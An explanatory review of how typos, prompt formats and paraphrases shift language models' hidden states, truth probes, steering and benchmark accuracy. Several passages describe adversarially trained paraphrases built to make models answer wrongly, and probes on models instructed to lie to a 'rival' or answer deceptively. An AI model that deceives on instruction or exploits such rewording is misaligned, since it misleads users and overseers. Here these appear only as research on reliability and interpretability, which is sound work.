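# How Surface Wording Affects Language Models' Internal Representations, and What It Means for Reliability

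## How text becomes internal states and how those states are read

A large language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. It turns each piece of the input into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and revises that vector many times before it produces a prediction. Researchers call these intermediate vectors hidden states, or activations. Anyone who has the model's weights, or parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training), can record the hidden states during a run. Small classifiers can then use them to detect features such as parts of speech, sentiment and whether a statement is true. Because recording hidden states requires the weights, most of this research uses openly released models, typically with between 1 and 70 billion parameters.

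Researchers still disagree about whether hidden states depend mostly on the content of a text or on its form. "The capital of Latvia is Riga" and "The captial of Latvia is Riga" make the same claim, although the second misspells "capital". If the states depend mostly on the claim, a classifier that uses them to recognise true statements should work on both. If they depend heavily on spelling, phrasing or layout, the classifier may work only on text that resembles its training examples. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) raised this question in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* because models' answers shift with trivial changes of wording. Fragile internal states might explain this tendency, which is known as prompt sensitivity.

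### From letters to vectors

Before text reaches a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a separate program called the tokenizer usually cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Each token in the tokenizer's fixed vocabulary has an integer ID. The model receives these IDs instead of letters and uses each one to look up a vector in a table. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues explain in *TokSuite* (2025) that most tokenizers keep common words whole and split rarer ones. The 14 tokenizers they compare have vocabularies ranging from 259 entries to more than 256,000, so a word that is one token for one model can be several for another. The tokenizer of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026).

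In the Riga sentence, "capital" is a common word, and most English tokenizers will keep it as one token. "Captial" probably has no token of its own, so the tokenizer has to build it from shorter tokens, perhaps "capt" and "ial". *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example: "young" is a single token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". The misspelling gives the model different starting vectors and shifts every later word one position along.

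The ID numbers for "capt" and "ial" don't show that the two pieces together nearly spell "capital". A common typo may even have its own vocabulary entry. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that "teh" is more likely to be a single token in a vocabulary built from web pages than in one built from edited prose. Either way, the model receives the two sentences as different inputs and has to compute any shared meaning that appears in its internal states.

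### Layers and the residual stream

That computation runs through a stack of layers. Llama 2-7B, an older open model that appears in many of these studies, has 32 of them, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

Attention updates the state at each position with information from other positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then processes each updated state separately. In these models, a position can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The states at "The" are therefore identical at every layer in the two Riga sentences, and the first difference appears at the misspelling. The words "of", "Latvia" and "is" start from the same table entries in both sentences, but their states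 can diverge as attention brings in information from the altered word.

After the last layer, an "unembedding" step converts the vector at each position into a score for each vocabulary entry and then into probabilities for the next token. At "is", the model computes how likely "Riga" is to follow, and at "Riga", it computes what might follow that. Each hidden state therefore has to carry information about the text so far and also prepare a prediction, which is one reason the choice of layer matters so much when researchers read hidden states.

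Llama 2-7B can often recover a word that arrives in unusual pieces, but misspelling clearly makes this harder than splitting alone. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, took words that the model normally receives as one token and split them artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked whether the state over the last piece was closer to the original word's table entry than to any other entry. At the best layer, about halfway up, this was true for more than 80% of the words. With a typo instead of an artificial split, the figure was about 40%, or 66% counting every word that matched in at least one layer. The test is strict, since a state could carry a word's meaning without being closest to that word's entry, so the meaning of the remaining third of the misspelled words may not be lost.

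Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how the same model repairs artificially split words. In its second layer, attention sends a signal from the first piece to the last, and the MLP combines that signal with the last piece's own vector. They found the same two steps in twelve models, spread over one to ten layers. Whether the repair works depends on where the word is split. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model's predictions for the next token hardly changed. But when it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft", apparently because it processed the "d" as the start of a new word.

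The repair is often good enough for the task. Tsuji and colleagues had models name a word from its definition. They used only definitions that each model handled correctly when clean, then inserted one stray character into the most important token. Accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.86 for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and to 0.95 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

### Building and scoring a probe

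A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a model's hidden states. To build one for truth, a researcher gathers statements such as "The capital of Latvia is Riga" and "The capital of Latvia is Vilnius", labels them true or false, runs them through the model and saves a hidden state for each from a chosen token and layer. The last token is a common choice because its state can draw on the whole statement. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) also tried averaging the states over all the tokens of a response, in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They chose the layer using a separate validation set, so the test data did not influence the choice. Which of the two methods worked better depended on the benchmark.

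Next comes the direction along which true and false statements differ. Logistic regression finds it by adjusting one weight per number in the hidden state until the weighted sum separates the two classes as well as possible. A simpler recipe needs no such adjustment:

v = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

Here the positive examples are the hidden states of true statements, and the negative examples are the hidden states of false ones. With either method, the probe scores a new input by projection, which means multiplying each number in the input's hidden state by the matching number in the direction and adding up the results.

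In a simplified example, each hidden state has only two numbers. The true statements average (3, 2) and the false ones (1, 1), so the difference between the averages is v = (2, 1). The midpoint, (2, 1.5), scores 5.5, which makes a natural cut-off. A new statement with the state (3, 1) scores 7 and is classified as true. But if the second number tracks sentence length, and the true statements in the sample merely happened to be longer, then a long false statement with the state (1, 6) scores 8 and is also classified as true. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that the difference of means retains every property that differs systematically between the classes. Separate controls are needed to rule out such accidental differences.

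Logistic regression has a different drawback. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) consider a case in which the direction for truth partly overlaps with the direction for an unrelated feature. Logistic regression tilts away from the unrelated feature to separate the sample cleanly, so the direction it finds no longer matches the direction for truth. But *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that logistic regression can separate two classes better than a direction computed from their means. A probe can therefore classify more accurately than another even though it is a worse guide to where the model represents the property.

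The usual measure of a probe is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Matching each true statement with each false one makes six pairs. The true statement scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

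The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a change of format lowered all five scores by 0.5, the AUC would still be 0.83, but anyone using a fixed cut-off of 0.5 would label every statement false. On simple true and false statements in their original wording, Haller and colleagues measured AUCs of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A lower AUC on reworded statements would indicate poorer separability if the researchers trained a new probe on the new wording, or poorer transfer if they reused the old one.

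### Changing a state during a run

Activation patching tests what a hidden state does by replacing it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure in which the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves its activations, and then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation overwritten by the saved copy. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the copied activation carries information about the landmark that later layers use. Copying a state from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can disagree when one component backs up another. Patching only traces what differs between the two prompts. Both of these are in English, so this pair cannot locate the parts of the model that handle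 English. Patching between the two Riga sentences would likewise trace the misspelling and its repair, but would reveal little about where the model stores the capital of Latvia.

Marks and Tegmark used patching to decide where to place their probes. They compared "The city of Chicago is in Canada" with the same sentence about Toronto, in a prompt that asked for a verdict of TRUE or FALSE. In LLaMA-2-13B, swapping the states over the city's name or at the end of the prompt, where the answer forms, changed the verdict. Swapping the states over the end of the statement, including its full stop, also affected it. They think information about the whole statement collects there, so they trained their probes on those states.

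Steering shifts a state along a chosen direction instead of replacing it. The researcher adds a vector, often a difference of means, multiplied by a number that sets the strength. The model's weights stay fixed. The remaining layers process the shifted state to produce the next prediction, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes. If the model uses a truth direction, adding that direction to the state of a false statement should make the model answer as though the statement were true. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that later findings of unreliability dampened early optimism about steering.

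### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

Patching and steering matter because a successful probe doesn't show whether the model's own predictions depend on the information the probe detects. The researcher trains the probe after the model is finished, and for a different task, so high accuracy shows only that the information is available in the states. Belinkov (2021) stresses this limit in *Probing Classifiers* and cites an experiment in which the model's training examples all had the same value for some linguistic property. The model had no reason to learn that property, but a probe could still learn to predict it from the model's states.

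*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines transformers that process sequences of nested brackets, a small case with a known mechanism. Probes could read which open bracket was next to close, as well as the nesting depth and a measure of distance. Deleting the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but performance collapsed when attention to the bracket that was next to close was blocked.

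Truth probes show a similar gap. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities, then used the probes' directions to steer LLaMA-2-13B on statements about Spanish vocabulary. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, for false statements that the model labels TRUE as confidently as true ones. The difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction only 0.13, although the two probes classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the gap nearly vanished (0.58 against 0.55). A steering effect shows that a direction influences the model's output, but it doesn't establish what the direction represents. A difference-of-means direction built from likely and unlikely text that contained no facts scored 0.70 on the smaller model, perhaps because true statements in that test set were nearly always the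 more probable ones.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct relies on also affect the model's answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked these features once by their weight in the probe and once by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. Only 11 to 14% of the top features appeared on both lists. Removing these shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When they ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the gap between shared and probe-only features shrank to 12% against 8.5%,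 so its size is less certain than its direction. All of these results come from one layer of one model, which was instructed to answer deceptively.

Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score more than removing the shared ones did. A rewording that mainly disturbs probe-only features could therefore change a truth probe's score without changing the model's answer. The answer could also change while the probe's score stays the same.

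## How much answers change when only the wording changes

A reliable model should judge "The capital of Latvia is Riga" the same way with or without a typo. Researchers test this on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. They reformat, misspell or rephrase the prompts and measure the change in accuracy. Results range from almost no change to a gap of 76 percentage points, partly because studies alter different parts of the prompt and score the answers differently.

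### Equivalent formats

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) studied layout alone in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. Their prompts contain an instruction, a few solved examples and a new case to solve. Each example has labelled fields, such as "Passage:" and "Answer:". They wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates alternative layouts for these fields. It can change the separator after a label, the spacing between fields, the capitalisation of labels and the numbering of options, for instance from "(A)" to "[A]". The words stay the same, so all the formats are equivalent.

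For each task, they measured the spread:

spread = accuracy in the best format − accuracy in the worst format

Running every format on every question would take a lot of compute, so the study used a multi-armed bandit algorithm. The algorithm tries a format on a small batch of questions, updates its estimate of that format's accuracy, and then favours the formats most likely to be the best. It spends half of its budget looking for the best format and half looking for the worst.

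Across 53 tasks, with ten random formats for each, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points for the open models tested, from the Llama 2 and Falcon families. The largest gap, 76 points, came from Llama 2-13B. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with 320 formats, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum 56. The gap persisted with larger models, more solved examples and extra training on following instructions. Changing the format could also change which model scored higher. When either Llama 2-13B or Llama 2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a second format about 14% of the time.

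### The effect of scoring

Sclar and colleagues mostly counted an answer as correct if the model gave the expected option a higher probability than any other valid option. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring answers by probability exaggerates prompt sensitivity, as does using software that accepts only one form of answer. For example, a model about to write "The correct option is B" might give very little probability to a bare "B" as its next token. Comparing the probabilities of the bare letters would then reveal little about the answer it would have written.

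The study tested seven models with twelve templates, which differed in their instructions and in how they asked for an answer. On multiple-choice questions, it scored the four open models twice, once by the probability they gave each option and once by asking another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, whether the written answer matched the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy under probability scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With Gemini as the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The templates also ranked the four open models much more consistently under the judge, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

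The steady scores are unlikely to result from a lenient judge accepting nearly everything, because human annotators largely agreed with the judge. Scoring software that recognised equivalent expressions also gave results about as steady as the judge's on a set of mathematics problems. Hua and colleagues did not rescore the tasks that Sclar and colleagues had used, so it is unclear how much of the 76-point gap would remain if they had.

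Accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change. For example, a new template might turn ten correct answers into wrong ones and ten wrong answers into correct ones. When the annotators checked answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, the model was consistently right or consistently wrong under all twelve templates on only 73% of the questions. The figure was 86% for ARC-Challenge and 52% for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The templates didn't change the wording of the questions themselves, so these results don't show how typos or paraphrases in a question affect models' answers.

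### Changes to the question itself

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, did alter the questions. They tested two commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open models. The prompts contained no solved examples. The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is for the change in its group that reduced accuracy the most.

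| Model | Misspelled, split or missing words, extra spaces | Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt | Added persona, emotional phrase or explanation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

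Claude Opus 4.5 lost nearly as much as the open models when the words themselves were damaged, though the damage was heavy. In the typo test, where each word had a 50% chance of being chosen for misspelling, Opus lost 4.28 points. Its largest loss, 6.49 points, came from random runs of extra spaces. Both commercial models have newer successors, which may do better.

Scoring probably still explains some of the results in the table. Romanou and colleagues let the models write freely but counted an answer only if its option letter was inside a special tag. When they put quotation marks around prompts that included solved examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.67%. Random guessing would score considerably higher on these benchmarks, so many of the model's outputs probably contained no answer the software could read.

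Some changes that are harmless in ordinary prose matter in code. Qwen3 32B solved 37.2% of programming problems in one set with clean prompts, but only 0.92% after word-level changes. Models often copied misplaced spaces from the prompts into their programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the code didn't run.

Romanou and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. They gave each answer a value of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and split the variance in two:

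total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The first part measures how much difficulty varies between questions, and the second measures how much correctness varies between versions of the same question. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all four of its versions and another in only two of four. The variance between the questions is 0.0625, and the average variance within them is 0.125, so wording accounts for two-thirds of the total. In the actual tests, it accounted for about half in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones.

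These shares can be large even when only a few answers change, because a model that gets nearly everything right has little total variance. Romanou and colleagues also ran each version only once, so they could not separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. They describe their estimate as an upper bound for this reason.

### Typing errors and attention

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) damaged the text more lightly, changing one letter in 10% of the words. They either replaced the letter with one from a neighbouring key or swapped it with the next letter. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the open model Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 0.845 to 0.706 with replaced letters and to 0.569 with swapped letters. Adding fillers such as "um" barely affected accuracy, which suggests that longer prompts were not the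 main problem.

Wrong keys also reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Over four benchmarks, with 100 questions from each, its average fell from 0.908 to 0.815 with reasoning turned off and from 0.905 to 0.758 with reasoning turned on. The drop with reasoning on is a net loss of 59 correct answers out of 400, too many to put down to chance. The difference between the two drops is less certain because it is only 22 answers. Romanou and colleagues found a small effect in the opposite direction, with step-by-step reasoning reducing the loss in Claude Opus 4.5 from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

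Some of these typos also changed the question, for example by turning "48" into "84". On GSM8K, the open models went from right to wrong 77% of the time when the swapped characters altered a number, and 33% of the time when they altered only words. GSM8K results therefore overstate sensitivity to meaning-preserving changes. But GPT-5.4 with reasoning also lost 19 points on a reading test and 23 on a test of choosing the best continuation of a passage, and altered numbers are unlikely to explain most of those losses.

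Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to "attention diversion", in which a typo breaks a word into unusual tokens that draw a disproportionate share of the model's attention. To test this, they ran four open models on misspelled GSM8K problems while restoring the clean prompt's attention pattern, its token vectors, or both. Restoring attention alone clearly lowered accuracy in three models, apparently because it directed them towards damaged words. Restoring the vectors alone clearly raised accuracy in only one. Restoring both recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models.

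The explanation is incomplete, though. Character errors typical of scanning software split words even more than typos did, yet they reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy only a little. The amount of diverted attention also did not predict which tasks would lose the most accuracy. And Zhu and colleagues could not check whether the same thing happens in GPT-5.4, because they had no access to its internal states.

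### Faulty paraphrases and small samples

Paraphrasing may also change a question's meaning by accident. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) reports accuracy losses of 0.06 to 0.10 on about 300 questions from each of two ARC sets. The two models tested, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, paraphrased the questions for each other. Automatic checks rejected empty, unchanged and very short rewrites, but none compared the meaning with the original. Checking by hand, Navarro Carranza found that some paraphrases had added or dropped information.

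A small share of faulty paraphrases could produce losses of this size. Qwen answered 90% of the original questions correctly on the easier set and 84% of the paraphrased ones. If a faulty paraphrase reduced Qwen to guessing among four options, faults in about 9% of the questions would explain the whole loss, since 0.09 × (0.90 − 0.25) is roughly 0.06. Romanou and colleagues had experts check their paraphrases, and the experts rated nearly all of them as good. The open models they tested lost at most 1.18 points when the prompts contained no solved examples, but up to 4.25 points when they did. The researchers also caution that paraphrases written by a model may make questions easier by standardising the language.

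Small samples can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a rewording changes whether 20 of 100 answers are correct, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The rewording has no effect on accuracy on average, but about 13% of such tests would still show a loss of six points or more. A result from one 100-question benchmark therefore deserves less weight than an average over several benchmarks.

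A model's answers can also vary randomly when the same prompt is repeated, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*. Their benchmark, ProtectionBench, asks a model what it would deal with first, for example a dog standing safely in shallow water or an e-book reader that has fallen in. They gave the model each prompt four times. With reasoning disabled, MiniMax M3 switched between the two choices on 75% of the prompts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so on 8%. If researchers asked MiniMax M3 each version of a question only once, they could easily mistake this variation for an effect of wording.

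Li and colleagues also took more care over their paraphrases. One model rewrote the 285 prompts, and two others independently checked whether each rewrite kept the meaning and constraints, read naturally and made a real change to the wording. The test used only the 262 rewrites that passed every check with both models.

A separate experiment directly compared a change of wording with a change of meaning. It used conversations in which a model had already stated that the object faced the greater risk, and either paraphrased that conclusion or removed it. The model dots3-note-prev chose the object 97.1% of the time with the original statement, 91.4% with the paraphrase and 81.5% with the conclusion removed. Paraphrasing the conclusion had some effect, but removing it had a larger one. In Qwen3.5-27B, neither edit had a clear effect.

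### Average and worst-case sensitivity

Most of these tests measure average sensitivity, the effect of a typical rewording. Worst-case sensitivity is the chance that at least one of several rewordings makes the model fail. It matters more when someone can keep rephrasing a request until a version works.

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to paraphrase factual questions, rewarding it when a paraphrase kept the meaning, according to a judge model, but led another model to a wrong answer. They then tested each model on paraphrases of questions it had originally answered correctly. On a set called SimpleQuestions, GPT-5 failed on 9.9% of these questions when given one paraphrase of each, and failed at least once on 26.0% when given five. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 34.8% and 71.1%.

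If every paraphrase had an independent 9.9% chance of causing an error, GPT-5 would fail at least one of five paraphrases on about 41% of the questions. The actual figure is 26.0%, which suggests that its errors cluster on particular questions and that it answers many others correctly in every rewording.

Neither rate describes ordinary use, because Yu and colleagues designed the paraphrases to cause errors. Their instructions suggested double negatives and archaic language. Taking the worst of five also magnifies any mistakes by the judge. In a check on another benchmark, human annotators accepted 83% of a sample of the paraphrases, while the judge had accepted 87% of the full set. If the judge wrongly accepted 4% of all paraphrases, a set of five would have about an 18% chance of containing at least one such mistake.

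## Four meanings of an unstable internal representation

Accuracy tests can show that a typo or a new layout changed a model's answer, but not what went wrong inside the model. Researchers who examine the hidden states sometimes conclude that a representation is brittle or unstable, which can mean at least four things.

Suppose a researcher compares the hidden states for correctly spelled and misspelled statements. Displacement means the misspelling moved the state. One measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Another is the share of variance in the states explained by wording rather than meaning. Loss of separability means true and false statements have become harder to tell apart, so that even a new probe trained on misspelled statements has a low AUC. Failed transfer means a probe trained only on correctly spelled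 statements has a low AUC on misspelled ones.

Changed use means that the layers after the state turn it into an answer in a different way. To measure this, the researcher makes the same edit to the state under both spellings and compares the effects on the answer.

The remedies differ too. Retraining a probe may fix failed transfer, but it can't recover a distinction that the state no longer contains.

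### A worked example

A toy model with three numbers in each hidden state shows how these findings come apart. In the original wording, true statements average (1, 0, 0) and false ones (−1, 0, 0), with random noise of standard deviation 0.5 on each number. For bell-shaped noise like this, *Bayesian Receiver Operating Characteristic Metric for Linear Classifiers* (2019) gives a formula for the AUC of any fixed linear probe, which amounts to:

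AUC = Φ(gap / (√2 × noise))

The gap is the difference between the two classes' average scores, the noise is the standard deviation of the scores within a class, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A probe that uses only the first number has a gap of 2 and noise of 0.5, so its AUC is Φ(2.83), or about 0.998.

Suppose the toy model's later layers add the first two numbers and answer "true" if the sum is positive. The table shows what happens under three imaginary rewordings. The old probe reads the first number, and the researcher trains the new probe on the reworded statements.

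| Wording | Average state, true and false | Distance moved | Cosine with original | Old probe AUC | New probe AUC | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (±1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 92% |
| Case A | (±1, 0, 10) | 10 | 0.10 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 92% |
| Case B | (0, ±1, 0) | 1.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.998 | 92% |
| Case C | (±0.1, 0, 0) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 56% |

Case A adds 10 to the third number, as a switch to another language might. In an even mixture of original and reworded statements, wording would account for about 93% of the variance and truth for about 4%. But neither the old probe nor the later layers use the third number, so the shift does no harm. A real probe would probably give the third number a little weight, which would barely affect the AUC but could cause a fixed cut-off to misclassify statements.

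In case B, the rewording moves the information about truth from the first number to the second. The old probe now does no better than chance, but a new probe trained on the new wording works as well as the old one did on the original. If the researcher trains a single probe on both wordings, the difference of means points along (1, 1, 0), and the probe's AUC is about 0.98 on either wording. The model's answers don't get worse, because its later layers happen to use the sum of those two numbers.

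Case C is the only rewording that destroys information about truth, even though it moves the state the least and leaves the cosine at 1 (the averages still point the same way). *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) proves a formula for the best AUC any scoring method could reach on data of this kind, and here the formula gives 0.61.

The answers get much worse in case C because the later layers receive less information, but those layers still add in the same way. Adding 2 to the first number raises the sum by 2 under all four wordings, so an intervention would show no change in how those layers use the representation.

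The model's use of a state can also change when the state itself does not. If a prompt gives the statement about Riga first and the instruction second, rewording the instruction cannot alter the states over the statement, because attention brings in nothing from later tokens. Any probe on those states will return the same scores. The new instruction could still change how later positions use those states, and so change the answer.

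### When a probe stops working

Both kinds of probe failure occur in real networks. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, produced them by training the model further instead of changing the text, but the diagnosis is the same. One training objective pushed the model's states towards simplified reconstructions of themselves. Afterwards, even freshly trained probes could not read facts that a probe had been able to read before, so the information was gone.

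Continued training also reduced old probes to near-chance performance within 1,500 steps, but this time the information was intact. Dingeto ran the old and new versions of the model on the same inputs and fitted a linear map (plus a constant shift) between the two sets of states, which restored the probes' performance in all nine tests. The fitting used no labels, so the map could not have relearned the right answers. A pure rotation, as in case B, recovered only about half of the lost performance. Recovering the rest required stretching some directions and shrinking others.

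A change in formatting alone can make a previously trained probe less accurate. In one test with random networks, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports that probes trained on numbered sentences were right 21% to 29% of the time on new numbered text. When the researchers removed the numbers from the same text, accuracy fell to 11% to 12%. Removing the numbers also shortened the input and shifted every later position, so the probes may have relied on position as much as on the numbers. The paper cautions that the failure doesn't show that the states had lost the information.

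Only new probes can test for that, which is why Haller and colleagues trained theirs on the altered statements. A single broader probe may succeed where narrow ones fail to transfer, as in case B. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found this for several kinds of truth and lying.

Retraining a probe for each wording can also make a stable representation look unstable. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) instructed Llama-3.1-8B to play a game in which it should report a secret bit from its prompt, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu wrote 14 variants of the instructions, trained a new probe for each on conversations with allies, and tested it on conversations with rivals. These probes' AUCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some instructions had reversed the model's representation of the bit. But a single probe,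 trained only under a reference instruction, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14 variants.

The new probes disagreed because they were trained on conversations with allies, who should always hear the truth. The true bit and the expected answer are the same in those conversations, so the training data cannot determine which of the two a probe learns to read. With rivals, the two are opposites. Under one variant, the old and new probes were both perfect on allies, but on the same rivals the old probe scored 0.986 and the new one scored 0.080. The low score doesn't indicate lost information, since reversing the probe's ranking would give 0.920.

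Keeping the old probe is not always safer than training a new one. Jayabahu also tried a version of the game where Gemma-2-9B had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe from the original game fell to 0.282, while probes trained on the new version reached 1.000. It is sensible to report both results and to train new probes on examples where truth and the expected answer differ.

Researchers can also measure the direction that separates true from false without testing transfer. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, had four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters support or refute statements, with and without a background passage. For each statement, they subtracted the state for the false response from the state for the true one, then compared the resulting vectors with and without the passage. The two vectors were almost at right angles in early layers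 and more closely aligned in the middle layers, but they never aligned completely.

Adarsh and colleagues also compared the vectors' lengths and found that the passage generally made them longer, which they describe as a greater separation between true and false. Longer vectors don't necessarily mean that statements are easier to classify, because that also depends on the noise. For example, if the noise in case C shrank tenfold along with the gap, the AUC would return to 0.998.

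The angle between two directions is a similarly limited measure of instability. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B before and after a round of reinforcement learning. The direction that separated reasoning tasks from factual recall rotated substantially, yet the two kinds of task remained easy to tell apart.

### From the state to the answer

One mathematical fact does connect separability with accuracy. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) considers the correct answer Z, the final hidden state R from which the model computes its output, the scores S that it gives the options, and the option Ẑ with the highest score. They obey

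H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

where H(Z | R) is the uncertainty about the correct answer that remains for someone who knows R, and likewise for the others. Each step from state to scores to choice can discard information but cannot add any. If the final state no longer distinguishes true from false, the answer can't either.

The rule applies only to the final state, because information missing from an earlier state may still reach the answer from another position. It also assumes an ideal reader, whereas a real probe may fail because it is too simple or has too few examples. An answer can also be wrong even when no information has been lost. The paper gives the example of a model that always scores option zero highest, even though the other option's score always reveals the correct answer.

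Something similar happens in a real language model. In one condition of an experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer identified the correct value in 74% of the cases that the model had answered wrongly, compared with about 2% by chance. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) measures such gaps using questions about cause and effect. It subtracts the accuracy of the model's yes/no answers from the accuracy of a probe on the same questions. To exclude probes that merely recognise the wording, it counts a probe's reading only if that reading reverses when the evidence supports the opposite causal direction.

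A state can also influence the output even when probes can read little from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows this in vision transformers, which process images, using an object-counting task. In the middle layers, patching the states at the objects' positions changed the model's prediction even though probes recovered little about the count from them. Jayabahu found a milder mismatch in Gemma-2-9B when steering along two directions at layer 32. The share of truthful answers to rivals ranged only from 37% to 52% with the direction from which the secret bit could be read better, but from 16% to 93% with the other. These shares cover only the cases in which the bit was 1.

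Losing readable information doesn't necessarily harm the output. The training that erased facts from Dingeto's models didn't change their overall skill at predicting text. But that skill is averaged over many tokens, which could hide errors on the few predictions that depended on the erased facts.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) comes closest to testing changed use under rewording. Nadaf built steering vectors for 12 tasks, such as giving the opposite or the plural of a word, and tried each vector on prompts with a different template. One template for opposites reads like ordinary English ("The opposite of hot is"), while another resembles computer code ("antonym(hot) ="). On the Gemma models, the vectors for plurals were at least 99.8% accurate in their own template and at least 99.4% in the others, so the later layers responded to the same intervention in almost the same way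 under every template. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest drop was 17.6 percentage points, for translation into Spanish.

Nadaf also checked whether the answer could be read from the model's intermediate states before steering. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the model's own unembedding step could not recover the answer at any layer. A small nonlinear probe recovered it in five of those ten. In the other five, steering worked although neither method recovered the answer, which shows how hard it is to prove that information is absent. However, the threshold for successful steering was low, at 10% accuracy.

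### Why a model should keep track of wording

One might expect an ideal model to have identical hidden states for every wording of a claim. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) formalizes this idea. It defines a nuisance as anything that affects the input but gives no information about the task, and a representation is invariant to a nuisance if the two are statistically independent. If a model's hidden states were invariant to wording, nobody could tell from them which wording the model had received.

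That standard is too strict for a language model, because a feature that is irrelevant to one task can be essential to another. The language of a question doesn't affect whether Riga is the capital of Latvia, but the model must keep track of it to reply in that language. It also needs to represent style to answer a formal letter formally, and spelling to proofread. If its internal states were the same for "captial" and "capital", it could not correct the typo.

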